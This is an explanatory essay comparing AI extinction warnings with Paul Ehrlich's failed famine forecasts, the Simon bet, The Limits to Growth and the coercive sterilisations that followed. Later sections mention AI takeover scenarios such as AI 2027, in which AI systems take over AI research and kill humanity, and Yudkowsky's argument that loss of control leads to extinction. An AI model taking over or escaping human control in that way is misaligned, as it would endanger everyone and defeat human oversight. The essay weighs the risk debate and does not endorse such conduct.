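# The comparison of AI doom warnings with Paul Ehrlich's failed population forecasts

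## What Ehrlich and The Limits to Growth forecast, and what happened

In 1968, the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death over the following decade. The famines did not come, and his name became a byword for failed expert warnings. People who doubt that advanced AI threatens human survival now cite him against those who warn that it does. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on what Ehrlich and his contemporaries forecast, and popular accounts get much of this wrong.

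The argument behind Ehrlich's forecast goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, who wrote in 1798 that population grows geometrically while the food supply grows only arithmetically. He concluded that unless births fell, hunger and disease would eventually limit the population, and critics still call such views Malthusian.

### The Population Bomb

Ehrlich studied butterflies. His famous book was a cheap, hastily written paperback. The public ignored it at first, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, and it climbed the best-seller lists only after he appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show* in 1970.

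The prologue of *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now." Later editions extended the period, and the opening quoted in Bauch's *The Bomb That Never Went Off* puts the deaths in "the 1970s and 1980s". The chapters are less definite than the prologue. Ehrlich wrote that if the optimists were right, the existing level of misery would last perhaps two more decades; if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists.

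When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can often say that the warning led people to prevent it. Ehrlich ruled out that defence, at least for the famines of the 1970s, by writing in his second sentence that they would happen despite any crash programs.

The book also contains three scenarios of the next fifteen years or so. In one, fallout from Chinese nuclear devices kills more than 100 million Americans. In another, a thermonuclear war leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. In the third, the "cheerful" one, perhaps half a billion people starve. Ehrlich said these were "just possibilities, not predictions", but then added that they showed "the kinds of disasters that will occur". Critics who quote the scenarios as forecasts are wrong, but Ehrlich's wording did a good deal to encourage that mistake.

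Ehrlich's forecasts became bolder as he became more famous. Ridley (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong*, quotes his explicit forecast that "at least 100-200 million people per year" would be starving to death within the coming decade. Ridley dates the quotation to 1968, but collections of failed Earth Day predictions trace it to the April 1970 issue of *Mademoiselle*.

Other lines that circulate under his name need more care:

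- **"Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come."** This was a forecast. PJ Media (2018) reprints it from the Smithsonian article. Ehrlich said it to CBS News in 1970, and by "the end" he meant a breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity.
- **The end of England by 2000.** Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, places this in the book. Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* more plausibly has him saying it on a promotional trip to Britain. The wording in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) is that, were he a gambler, he "would take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". It was a remark, though one with odds attached, and the odds were absurd.
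- **65 million American deaths.** The figure belongs to a scenario, an essay in *The Progressive* in 1970 that Ehrlich wrote as if looking back from the year 2000.
- **American life expectancy of 42 by 1980.** Ridley reports this as a warning. It comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine piece in which an imaginary government report supplies the number. Author Wars' *Eco-Catastrophe!* lists the piece as short fiction, which science-fiction anthologies reprinted.

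Ehrlich's critics also attribute other people's words to him. Bauch says he wrote that India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980, but in the book Ehrlich is quoting Raymond Ewell, whom he cites as an expert on Indian food. Ehrlich plainly agreed with Ewell, since he said he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, "if ever".

### The record

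Even with the scenarios and the misquotations set aside, the forecasts were wrong. *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* (Nater, 2026), written for Population Connection, the advocacy group Ehrlich co-founded, puts famine deaths since the late 1960s at several million. The forecast of "hundreds of millions" of deaths in one decade was therefore well over ten times too high. The 1970 figure, which adds up to one or two billion deaths over ten years, was more than a hundred times too high.

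The wider statistics also moved contrary to Ehrlich's forecasts. The table's figures for population, death rate and life expectancy come from Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, and those for fertility and yield are rounded from United Nations data.

| World measure | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.5 billion (1968) | 8.3 billion |
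| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 12 (1968) | 8 (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 57 years (1968) | 73 years (2023) |
| Births per woman | about 5 (1968) | about 2.2 |
| Cereal yield, tonnes per hectare | about 1.4 (1961) | about 4 |

Reason adds that the share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024. The 8.2 percent figure is the UN's estimate for the whole world, so the comparison somewhat overstates the decline, but the share undoubtedly fell.

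Ehrlich was nearly right about population. He gave a doubling time of about 37 years, which would take the world from 3.5 billion people to 7 billion in 2005, and it reached 7 billion around 2011. He went wrong in reasoning from population growth to famine. Because medicine had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, he expected their populations to double every 20 to 35 years and food production to fall behind. The hungry countries would then need far more imports than they could find, and the death rate would rise until their populations shrank. Three things kept this from happening.

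The first was higher crop yields. Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders had developed wheat with short, stiff stems that could hold up the heavy heads of grain produced with fertiliser, and new rice varieties worked similarly. Governments and research institutes spread the seed, along with fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, in the campaign known as the Green Revolution. Ehrlich knew about the new varieties and wrote, correctly, that nobody could yet judge their potential, but he based his plans on the assumption that they would fail. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Bauch writes that the country became self-sufficient in food sometime in the 1970s.

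Ehrlich also argued that American food surpluses were gone and that Canada, Australia and Argentina would sell food only to countries able to pay. He assumed that poor countries would remain unable to pay. Many of them grew richer and bought the food they did not grow, as industrial England had done in the nineteenth century. Hunger persists, but the historian Derek Hoff wrote in The Conversation in 2018 that its causes were primarily political.

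Birth rates then fell. Ehrlich described the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth rates that accompanies industrialisation, but treated it as something that had happened to rich countries. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025* (2025) points out that it happens to nearly every society as it grows wealthier and better educated, often faster in those that start later. The world's population growth rate was peaking in the mid-1960s, as Ehrlich was working on the book, so food production had to outpace population growth that was already slowing.

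Borlaug did not think the danger had passed. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he said the Green Revolution had provided a "breathing space" of about three decades, and warned that its success would be "ephemeral" without a curb on reproduction. Fertility did fall, mostly without the compulsion that Ehrlich thought might be necessary.

### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon argued, against Ehrlich, that scarcity eventually makes materials cheaper than before, because high prices lead people to look for new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if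 the basket cost less. After inflation, all five metals fell in price, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

Ehrlich would have won most ten-year versions of the bet he lost to Simon. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2010) simulated buying the same basket in every year from 1900 and repricing it ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8 percent. Over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5 percent. Simon's win, long cited as proof that resources do not run short, came in one of the fifteen worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich in the series.

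That result vindicates Ehrlich less than it seems to. The 99 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about eleven independent decades, and the data stop in 2008, at the end of the best ten-year run for metal prices on record. Our World in Data scored each metal separately by calendar decade and found a roughly even split. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* compared metal prices with American blue-collar wages instead of consumer prices, and found that Simon wins 54.2 percent of 110 periods. The long-run trend is more telling. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet real prices of these metals are close to their 1900 levels, which supports Simon's view of minerals and contradicts Ehrlich's.

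The metals had little to do with famine or ecology, and Ehrlich later said so. He and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered a second bet on fifteen trends between 1994 and 2004. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) recounts that these included more carbon dioxide in the air, higher temperatures and fewer species. Simon refused, saying such measures were too remote from human welfare. Carbon dioxide and temperature both rose.

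### The Limits to Growth

Ehrlich endorsed *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and critics usually group it with his own book, but it made a different kind of claim. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a European think tank. It was based on World3, a computer model that simulates how population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another from 1900 to 2100.

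The standard run keeps the historical relationships unchanged, and growth ends because resources are depleted. As industry grows and uses up the easy deposits, extraction takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it. Output and food per person peak in the early decades of the twenty-first century, and population starts to decline around 2030. If the resources in the model are doubled, collapse comes later and is caused by pollution instead. Other runs, in which people deliberately stabilise population and industrial capital, avoid collapse. The Limits to Growth concluded that, on existing trends, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

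The Limits to Growth did not forecast collapse by 2000, although people often say it did. None of its model runs is a dated prediction of that kind, and in the standard run the world is still growing in 2000. The confusion probably comes partly from a table of mineral reserves. For petroleum, the table listed 31 years of supply at constant use, 20 years if use kept growing exponentially, and 50 years with the same growth if the true reserves were five times as large. Readers who noticed only the 20-year figure concluded that the book, published in 1972, predicted oil would run out in 1992.

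Researchers have since checked the model against events. Graham Turner's *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 tracked the standard run well. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) found the closest fit with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources that ends in collapse and one with rapid technological progress that ends in a milder decline. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Arjuna Nebel and colleagues, refitted the model to recent data and still got overshoot and collapse, with the peaks somewhat later. These results don't confirm the forecast, because the scenarios run close together until about the present, and a good fit so far mostly shows that the model can reproduce growth. The dispute is about the downturn, which was forecast to begin only around now.

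### Coercion

Ehrlich called for population control at home through incentives and penalties, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." Abroad, he favoured ending food aid to countries he thought had no hope of feeding themselves, a group that probably included India. His reputation has suffered most from a passage about a plan to sterilise all Indian men with three or more children. He wrote that the United States should have supported the plan with helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments: "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

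India did something close to it a few years later. During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, officials had sterilisation quotas and could lose their pay if they missed them. Some authorities made ration cards conditional on the operation. The Shah Commission, the official inquiry that followed, counted about 10.7 million sterilisations in two years, more than 8 million of them in 1976–77, and 1,774 deaths. About 6 million of the 8 million were vasectomies and the rest were operations on women, though popular accounts often describe all 8 million as men. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people were forced.

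Ehrlich's part in this is much less certain than his critics suggest. The Washington Examiner traces the programme to his chapter, but he was endorsing a proposal that India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had floated in 1967, before the book was published. The World Bank and Lyndon Johnson's administration were also pressing India on population in those years. According to *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, which the geographer Danny Dorling posted on his website, Ehrlich's stress on population growth "influenced oppressive policies". Bauch, who is no admirer of Ehrlich, thinks it is unfair to hold him personally responsible. The evidence supports the claim that Ehrlich helped make coercion respectable among educated Westerners, but it does not show that the Emergency would have gone differently without him.

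*The Limits to Growth* has a better-documented link than Ehrlich to China's one-child policy, which began around 1980. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh showed in *Just One Child* (2008) that Song Jian, a missile scientist, came across Club of Rome-style population modelling on a trip to Europe in 1978 and built the projections that helped persuade China's leaders. According to health ministry figures from 2013, Chinese doctors had performed 336 million abortions and 196 million sterilisations since 1971. Those totals include voluntary procedures and several years before the policy, but coercion was widespread.

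In the book's last chapter, "What if I'm wrong?", Ehrlich adapted Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a mistaken believer loses nothing. He argued that action would save the world if his alarm was justified, and that people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier" if it was not. He did not count the harm to people whom governments would operate on by force.

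### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich conceded details but never his thesis. Forty years after the book came out, he told Publishers Weekly, in *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, that the Green Revolution had succeeded beyond what he and his wife expected. But Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argued in *The Population Bomb Revisited* that the book's basic message was more important than ever, and that same year he called the book "way too optimistic". When critics attacked him after a television interview in 2022–23, he replied on Twitter that if he was always wrong, "so is science", since his work was always peer-reviewed.

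His admirers' best argument is that the harm fell on the environment instead. Population Connection's *June 2026* (2026) quotes Ehrlich saying that humanity had financed the population problem "with a credit card issued by the atmosphere." Nater adds that modern agriculture fed people but damaged forests, water, species and the climate, and that humanity has now crossed seven of the nine "planetary boundaries" that some earth scientists use to mark safe limits. Much of that damage is real, but this is a different forecast from the one in the prologue. It is about harm to the environment rather than to people, it gives no date, and nobody could have refuted it in 1980.

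The tributes after Ehrlich's death in March 2026 mostly focused on things other than his forecasts. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) emphasised his work on co-evolution, his Crafoord Prize and the nature reserve he helped establish. In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a retrospective calling him a visionary. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected that the retrospective gave his most influential book a single paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and left out the sterilisations. Nater, who was on Ehrlich's side, was more candid than the retrospective. She said his openness to coercion deserved criticism and that, as far as her organisation knew, he had never publicly disowned it. She called him "the boy who cried wolf", but warned that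 the mass deaths he predicted may still happen if humanity does not change course.

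## Who makes the comparison, and what they claim by it

Critics were comparing AI warnings with Ehrlich's forecasts well before he died. The fullest version is *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), an essay by Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper scares about new technology. Big Think and HumanProgress republished it. The essay criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has argued for two decades that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. He had just repeated the argument in *Time*, a week after an open letter called for AI laboratories to pause their most powerful training runs for six months.

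### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

Pessimists Archive opens with Ehrlich's line about the end coming within fifteen years and suggests that a reader in 2023 could easily mistake it for Yudkowsky's. It pairs the line with Yudkowsky's statement in *Time* that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that everyone on Earth dies. The two statements are equally grim, but Yudkowsky's applies only if somebody builds such a system and gives no date, whereas Ehrlich gave a date and attached no condition.

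The next two statements are more alike. Ehrlich wrote that most victims of the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born. Yudkowsky once gave children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which implies a date. Those children will start kindergarten around 2028, so it is too early to judge the remark, and a fair chance of survival is a much weaker forecast than certain famine.

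Pessimists Archive also calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists who tell people to wait for death. It cites Ehrlich's line about the "battle to feed all of humanity" and Yudkowsky's admission that he sees no hopeful outcomes under his own model of events. The charge is wrong for both men, because Ehrlich wanted governments to force down birth rates and Yudkowsky wanted them to halt AI training. The same essay attacks them for those proposals a few paragraphs later.

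Pessimists Archive also argues from psychology that evolution disposes people to see doom where there is none, that evil machines have been a staple of science fiction for a century, and that both men have staked too much on their positions to question them. Its other objections are technical. Chess, Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of losing to a superior intelligence, has fixed rules, and a program can practise it against itself millions of times, which nobody can do with the real world. Greater intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. Pessimists Archive also denied that anyone was close to building such a system, a claim that is much harder to defend now than it was in 2023. If these technical objections are right, they are the most important part of the essay, but they don't depend on the failure of Ehrlich's forecasts.

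The last parallel is between the people who believed the warnings. Pessimists Archive argues that many well-meaning, logical people believed Ehrlich, including the governments of India and China, and that this led to forced sterilisation and the one-child policy. It says similar people, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the pause letter.

The essay combines three claims that need different evidence: that forecasts of doom have a bad record, that the people who make them never admit error, and that acting on them does harm. Most people who cite Ehrlich against AI warnings rely on the bad record, and some also argue that acting on the warnings does harm, but few distinguish the three claims.

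### Andreessen's manifesto

Technology optimists in Marc Andreessen's circle often bring up Ehrlich, and Andreessen comes very close to the comparison without making it. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He also sits on a science and technology council that advises the American president, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

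In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. He lists twelve names under which it operates, the first being "existential risk" and the last "the limits of growth". He never names Ehrlich, but he goes further than an analogy by treating fear of AI and fear of overpopulation as one movement that keeps changing its name. He says many of its ideas derive from communism.

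The rest of the manifesto doesn't name Ehrlich, but it takes Julian Simon's side of their old argument. To show that technology can solve any material problem, Andreessen gives a list that includes electric light, vaccines and "We had a problem of starvation, so we invented the Green Revolution". He thinks the planet is badly underpopulated and could easily hold 50 billion people. He concedes that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits", and concludes that only technology can keep growth going. His "patron saints" include Simon, who won the bet on metal prices, as well as Matt Ridley, the Twitter account of Pessimists Archive, and Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich.

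Soon afterwards, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis complained to Andreessen that critics of AI were reviving the argument that the world is running out of everything. Andreessen agreed and traced the mentality back as much as 140 years, to communism and to the Fabians, the British socialists who favoured gradual reform. He did not mention Ehrlich in his answer. He may have named Ehrlich in another of his many interviews, but the precedent he relies on is nuclear power, which he believes was stopped by needless fear. He was still using it in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025), which discusses how the nuclear debates resemble those over AI.

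His evidence for a single movement is thin. He told Pethokoukis that a person's opinion of nuclear power is enough to predict nearly all of their other political views. In the same conversation he said the manifesto would be worth writing if it reached another dozen Elon Musks, but Musk doesn't fit that pattern. Musk builds rockets and worries that there are too few babies, yet he also signed the pause letter.

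### Other users of the comparison

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at CSIS, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, along with the population bomb, peak oil and a 1964 *New Republic* article announcing an age of famine. He therefore thinks the interesting question is why people make such predictions. He suggests they are modelled on the fear of nuclear war, which he accepts could once have ended civilisation. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic government and an internet that rewards frightening stories.

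One of the failed predictions he lists was nearly right. He mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some later estimates are well above 20 million.

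Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman*, a conservative editorial published on 11 September 2026, groups three quotations: Ehrlich on 100 to 200 million people starving each year, Greta Thunberg on climate change wiping out humanity, and Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, on AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Only Ehrlich was making an unqualified forecast of his own. Thunberg was passing on a warning she attributed to a climate scientist. Coxon had written that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could do this, and the editorial quotes those words further down.

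The editorial board also mocks Jimmy Carter for saying in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. Carter was describing what would happen if consumption kept rising by 5 percent a year. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* made the same mistake when they took its table of reserves as a prediction.

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the same comparison as these critics but draws a different conclusion. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he calls people who warn of AI catastrophe a "millenarian death cult" and thinks computers have given such groups a false air of objectivity. Ehrlich made back-of-the-envelope calculations, World3 then added charts and numbers to his ideas, and AI forecasters now support theirs with curves of rising machine intelligence. Recht's complaint is partly political. Drawing on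 the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that once experts turn a decision into a technical matter, everybody else loses the right to take part in it.

But Recht does not conclude that people can relax. He points out that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes AI systems taking over AI research and in one ending killing humanity, are drawn from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts" because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars are trying to build. Ehrlich, by contrast, was predicting famines that no one was spending trillions to cause.

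This is the most original use of the comparison, and it undermines the others. If companies are deliberately working through the early steps of a scenario, Ehrlich's failure gives little reason to think those steps won't happen. Recht overstates his point when he says the companies want a machine god that either kills people or keeps them as pets. The companies plan to build the capabilities, but it is the forecasters who add the loss of control, and that needs a separate argument. A plan can also be a good basis for a forecast when the planners have the money to carry it out.

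### Whether acting on the forecasts does harm

Demsas observes that policies were adopted to prevent a famine that never arrived. Critics' most serious moral charge against AI warnings is that frightened people did terrible things to prevent a disaster that was not coming, and may do so again. Pessimists Archive calls the pause letter "ethically ruinous" because, it argues, AI would help discover drugs, so slowing it would kill people. Lewis worries more about regulation that would slow economies and hurt the poor most.

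The charge applies very differently to the two proposals of 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Under his plan, governments would track every advanced chip sold and, if necessary, destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

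India's officials restricted what people could do with their own bodies, and most of those people were poor and had no say. The letter would have restricted a handful of rich companies with lawyers and lobbyists, so comparing it to forced sterilisation looks absurd. The comparison is less absurd for Yudkowsky's plan, since airstrikes kill people and a war would kill many who had never heard of the dispute. He would reply that states enforce any agreement they take seriously this way, and that he was proposing action by governments under a treaty. Even so, if governments acted on his forecast and it was mistaken, people would have died as a direct result, as some may have because of Ehrlich's.

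The cases also differ in reversibility. A vasectomy in a crowded camp in 1976 was permanent for nearly everyone who had one, whereas a company can restart a training run. Critics can fairly answer that temporary controls tend to last. Andreessen says American regulators approved no new nuclear plant for 40 years. The actual gap between construction approvals was 34 years, from 1978 to 2012, which still supports his point. A government may keep restrictions in force for a generation, even though it could lift them at any time, because nobody in office gains by lifting them.

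Even a brief delay in AI does harm. Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", and told Pethokoukis that people overlook them because the victims are invisible. He is right that these deaths count. "Murder" is the wrong word, since it normally requires an intention to kill, but the number of deaths matters more than what we call them.

Weighing the deaths caused by delaying AI against the benefit of a pause requires an estimate of the risk. More than 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, and a six-month pause postponed that benefit by the full six months, about 300,000 more people would die. With 8.3 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about one chance in 28,000. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the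 figure becomes one in 2,800. Andreessen's argument therefore works only if the danger is tiny or a pause would do almost nothing to reduce it. The second is quite possible, because a pause might let less careful developers catch up.

That arithmetic should worry anyone who remembers Ehrlich, though, because it has the same form as his version of Pascal's wager. If the catastrophe is large enough, the calculation can justify almost any remedy, including the compulsory sterilisation that Ehrlich wanted to support with helicopters and surgical instruments. His example is a good reason to distrust remedies that are violent, permanent or imposed on people who cannot object, even when the calculation seems to justify them.

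The harm done by the sterilisations in India does not show that the AI forecast is false. The sterilisations would have been just as cruel if the famines had come, and it was better wheat, richer importers and falling birth rates that prevented the famines. Lewis writes that exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy, which is true, but somebody first has to show that the fear of AI is exaggerated. At most, the harm in India is a reason to demand more evidence before accepting a drastic remedy.

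### Whether Ehrlich acted reasonably

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, examines how far a bad remedy should discredit the idea behind it. The dialogue is about eugenics and does not mention AI. Alexander warns that "character views are not author views".

Adraste wants to keep eugenics taboo because it led to forced sterilisations, between 60,000 and 150,000 of them in the United States. Alexander interrupts in his own voice to say that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million, with Ehrlich's full consent, and that Ehrlich later collected prizes. Ehrlich's book shows his consent, but not that his ideas caused India's sterilisation campaign. Beroe, the second character, replies that by Adraste's rule environmentalism should be ten times as discredited as eugenics. She doesn't believe it should be, because she thinks a broad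 movement can contain both vile and valuable ideas, and that the vile ones don't count against the rest.

The two reach fairly similar views. Beroe grants that past atrocities cast "deontological shadows", meaning that people rightly avoid whole categories of action because similar actions went so badly before. But she would rarely apply this to speech or belief, because a society that forbids opinions loses its ability to correct mistakes. Alexander says he agrees with her on this. Under her distinction, people would be wary of bombing to enforce a halt to AI development but free to judge the forecast on its merits.

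A third character, Coria, appears only in the last footnote and argues that Ehrlich "did nothing wrong" in expectation. Coria says that population trends pointed to disaster, that hardly any forecaster had allowed for the Green Revolution, and that if Ehrlich had been right, only mass sterilisation could have saved the world. Ehrlich also took his case to governments rather than acting alone, and Coria holds that governments have the authority to override individual rights in an emergency, as they did with Covid lockdowns. Coria accepts that the result was terrible but calls Ehrlich "stupid but not evil", comparing him to someone who hugs a friend and unknowingly bursts an aneurysm. Coria concludes that people who hope to do better will have to be more intelligent rather than more moral.

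Beroe objects that this could justify anything. Alexander refuses to endorse Coria's conclusion but admits that the problem bothers him, because he finds it hard to identify a stopping point between Coria's position and a state that does almost nothing.

Coria is right that people should judge a decision by what the decider could have known, but Ehrlich could have known more than Coria allows. He knew about the new crop varieties and still planned as though they would fail. Sterilisation was also not the only way. By his own account, no crash program could prevent the famines of the 1970s, and sterilising people would not have reduced the number who already needed food.

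Coria's appeal to lawful government is weaker. India ran its sterilisation campaign during the Emergency, with opposition leaders in prison, so the public deliberation that was supposed to make coercion legitimate never took place. Anger over the sterilisations was one of the main reasons voters removed Indira Gandhi when she finally held an election in March 1977.

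## Whether failed forecasts of disaster are evidence about AI

People who cite Ehrlich against AI warnings seldom write their reasoning out in full. The strong version goes:

1. Past forecasts of doom failed.
2. The warning about AI is a forecast of doom.
3. Therefore the warning about AI will fail.

This argument is invalid, since both premises could be true and AI could still kill everyone. Changing the first premise to "all forecasts of doom fail, including future ones" would make it valid, but would assume what is in dispute. Similarly, the fact that a woman of 80 has woken up alive on about 29,000 consecutive mornings does not imply that she is immortal.

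Careful critics mean something more modest:

1. Most past forecasts of a certain kind failed.
2. The warning about AI is a forecast of that kind.
3. AI does not differ from the earlier cases in ways that matter much.
4. Therefore people should have less confidence in the warning than its arguments alone would give them.

Judging AI warnings by the record of past disaster forecasts is reasonable in principle, and insurers judge drivers in a similar way. But it requires a fair count of past forecasts and a good reason to group AI warnings with them, and history alone cannot show that AI is a typical case.

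How much a failed forecast counts against a new one also depends on what the two have in common. In 2018 Ehrlich told an interviewer that the collapse of civilisation was a "near certainty" within decades. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a post on the Neurologica blog, replied that his old mistake did not prove him wrong this time, but was a reason for scepticism because he might still be relying on the same false premises. That is a sensible rule, and it makes Ehrlich's record much better evidence about his own later forecasts than about anyone else's. At most, AI researchers share his habit of extending a trend until it ends in disaster, not his theory of food and population.

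### A worked example

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession uses a past record to estimate the chance of success in the next case as (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). It treats the cases as alike and assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before any cases were observed. The added numbers stop a short run of failures from producing a probability of zero.

In the table, a "success" is an alarm that came true. The counts are imaginary, because nobody has an agreed list.

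| Imaginary record | Calculation | Estimate for the next alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 alarms, none came true | 1/21 | 4.8% |
| The same 19 plus Ehrlich | 1/22 | 4.5% |
| 25 alarms, five came true | 6/27 | 22% |

Adding Ehrlich's famous failure to 19 others lowers the estimate by only about a fifth of a percentage point. Adding five alarms that came true raises it almost fivefold. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference class. A list of prophecies of the end of the world will contain none that came true, while a list of scientists' warnings about industrial products will include correct ones about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

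The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any list of past cases can be used to estimate the risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They are criticizing people who put numbers on AI doom, but their objection applies equally to critics who use Ehrlich to put the number near zero.

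Even the least favourable record in the table gives an estimate of a few percent. Under Laplace's rule, the estimate would fall to one in a thousand only after 998 failures with no successes. The exact figure deserves little trust, because the rule gives 50 percent when there are no cases, which is absurd for the end of the world. A common alternative, which adds half a success and one case, gives 2.4 percent for the same 20 failures.

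People who worry about AI often give higher numbers, though not enormously higher. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. If a critic persuaded Hubinger to lower his estimate to 4.5 percent, the critic would be right about the forecast, but the case for action would change little. By the arithmetic given earlier, a six-month pause would still be worthwhile if it removed a thousandth of that risk.

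Disasters that people prevented make the count harder still. If five of the 20 failed alarms were about real dangers that people averted, leaving them out gives 1/17, or 5.9 percent, and counting them as correct warnings gives 6/22, or 27 percent. The Neurologica post gives the example of Y2K, a fault that made older software misread the year 2000. Programmers spent much of the 1990s fixing it. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the public tends to remember such cases as experts being humiliatingly wrong. But one reader also recalled that roughly half of small businesses had done nothing about Y2K and came to little harm, so the danger was probably partly prevented and partly exaggerated.

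The Neurologica post also counts the Green Revolution as prevention, a defence that Ehrlich had ruled out for himself.

### The "coffeepocalypse"

In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay "Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument", Scott Alexander attacks the practice of dismissing AI risk because earlier fears proved unfounded. He is responding to a Twitter thread in which someone argued that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He says the usual example is overpopulation or global cooling. He parodies the reasoning by concluding that AI is a kind of fish because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish.

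Alexander then looks for a better argument behind the bad one. People may mean that most technologies turn out fine, but he points out that overpopulation isn't a technology. They may mean that the world has never ended, but he replies that the overpopulation warnings were of mass death, not extinction, and that plenty of prophecies of mass death came true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. These are odd examples, and one reader replied that a sceptical acquaintance would say nobody had predicted any of them far enough ahead. That seems right about the Black Death but wrong about the war, which many people saw coming during the 1930s.

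Alexander also considers whether critics mention coffee to remind people of a long list of needless panics. He answers with dangers that people took seriously too late, including tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda. To use the list of panics as a guide, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and that it may be impossible.

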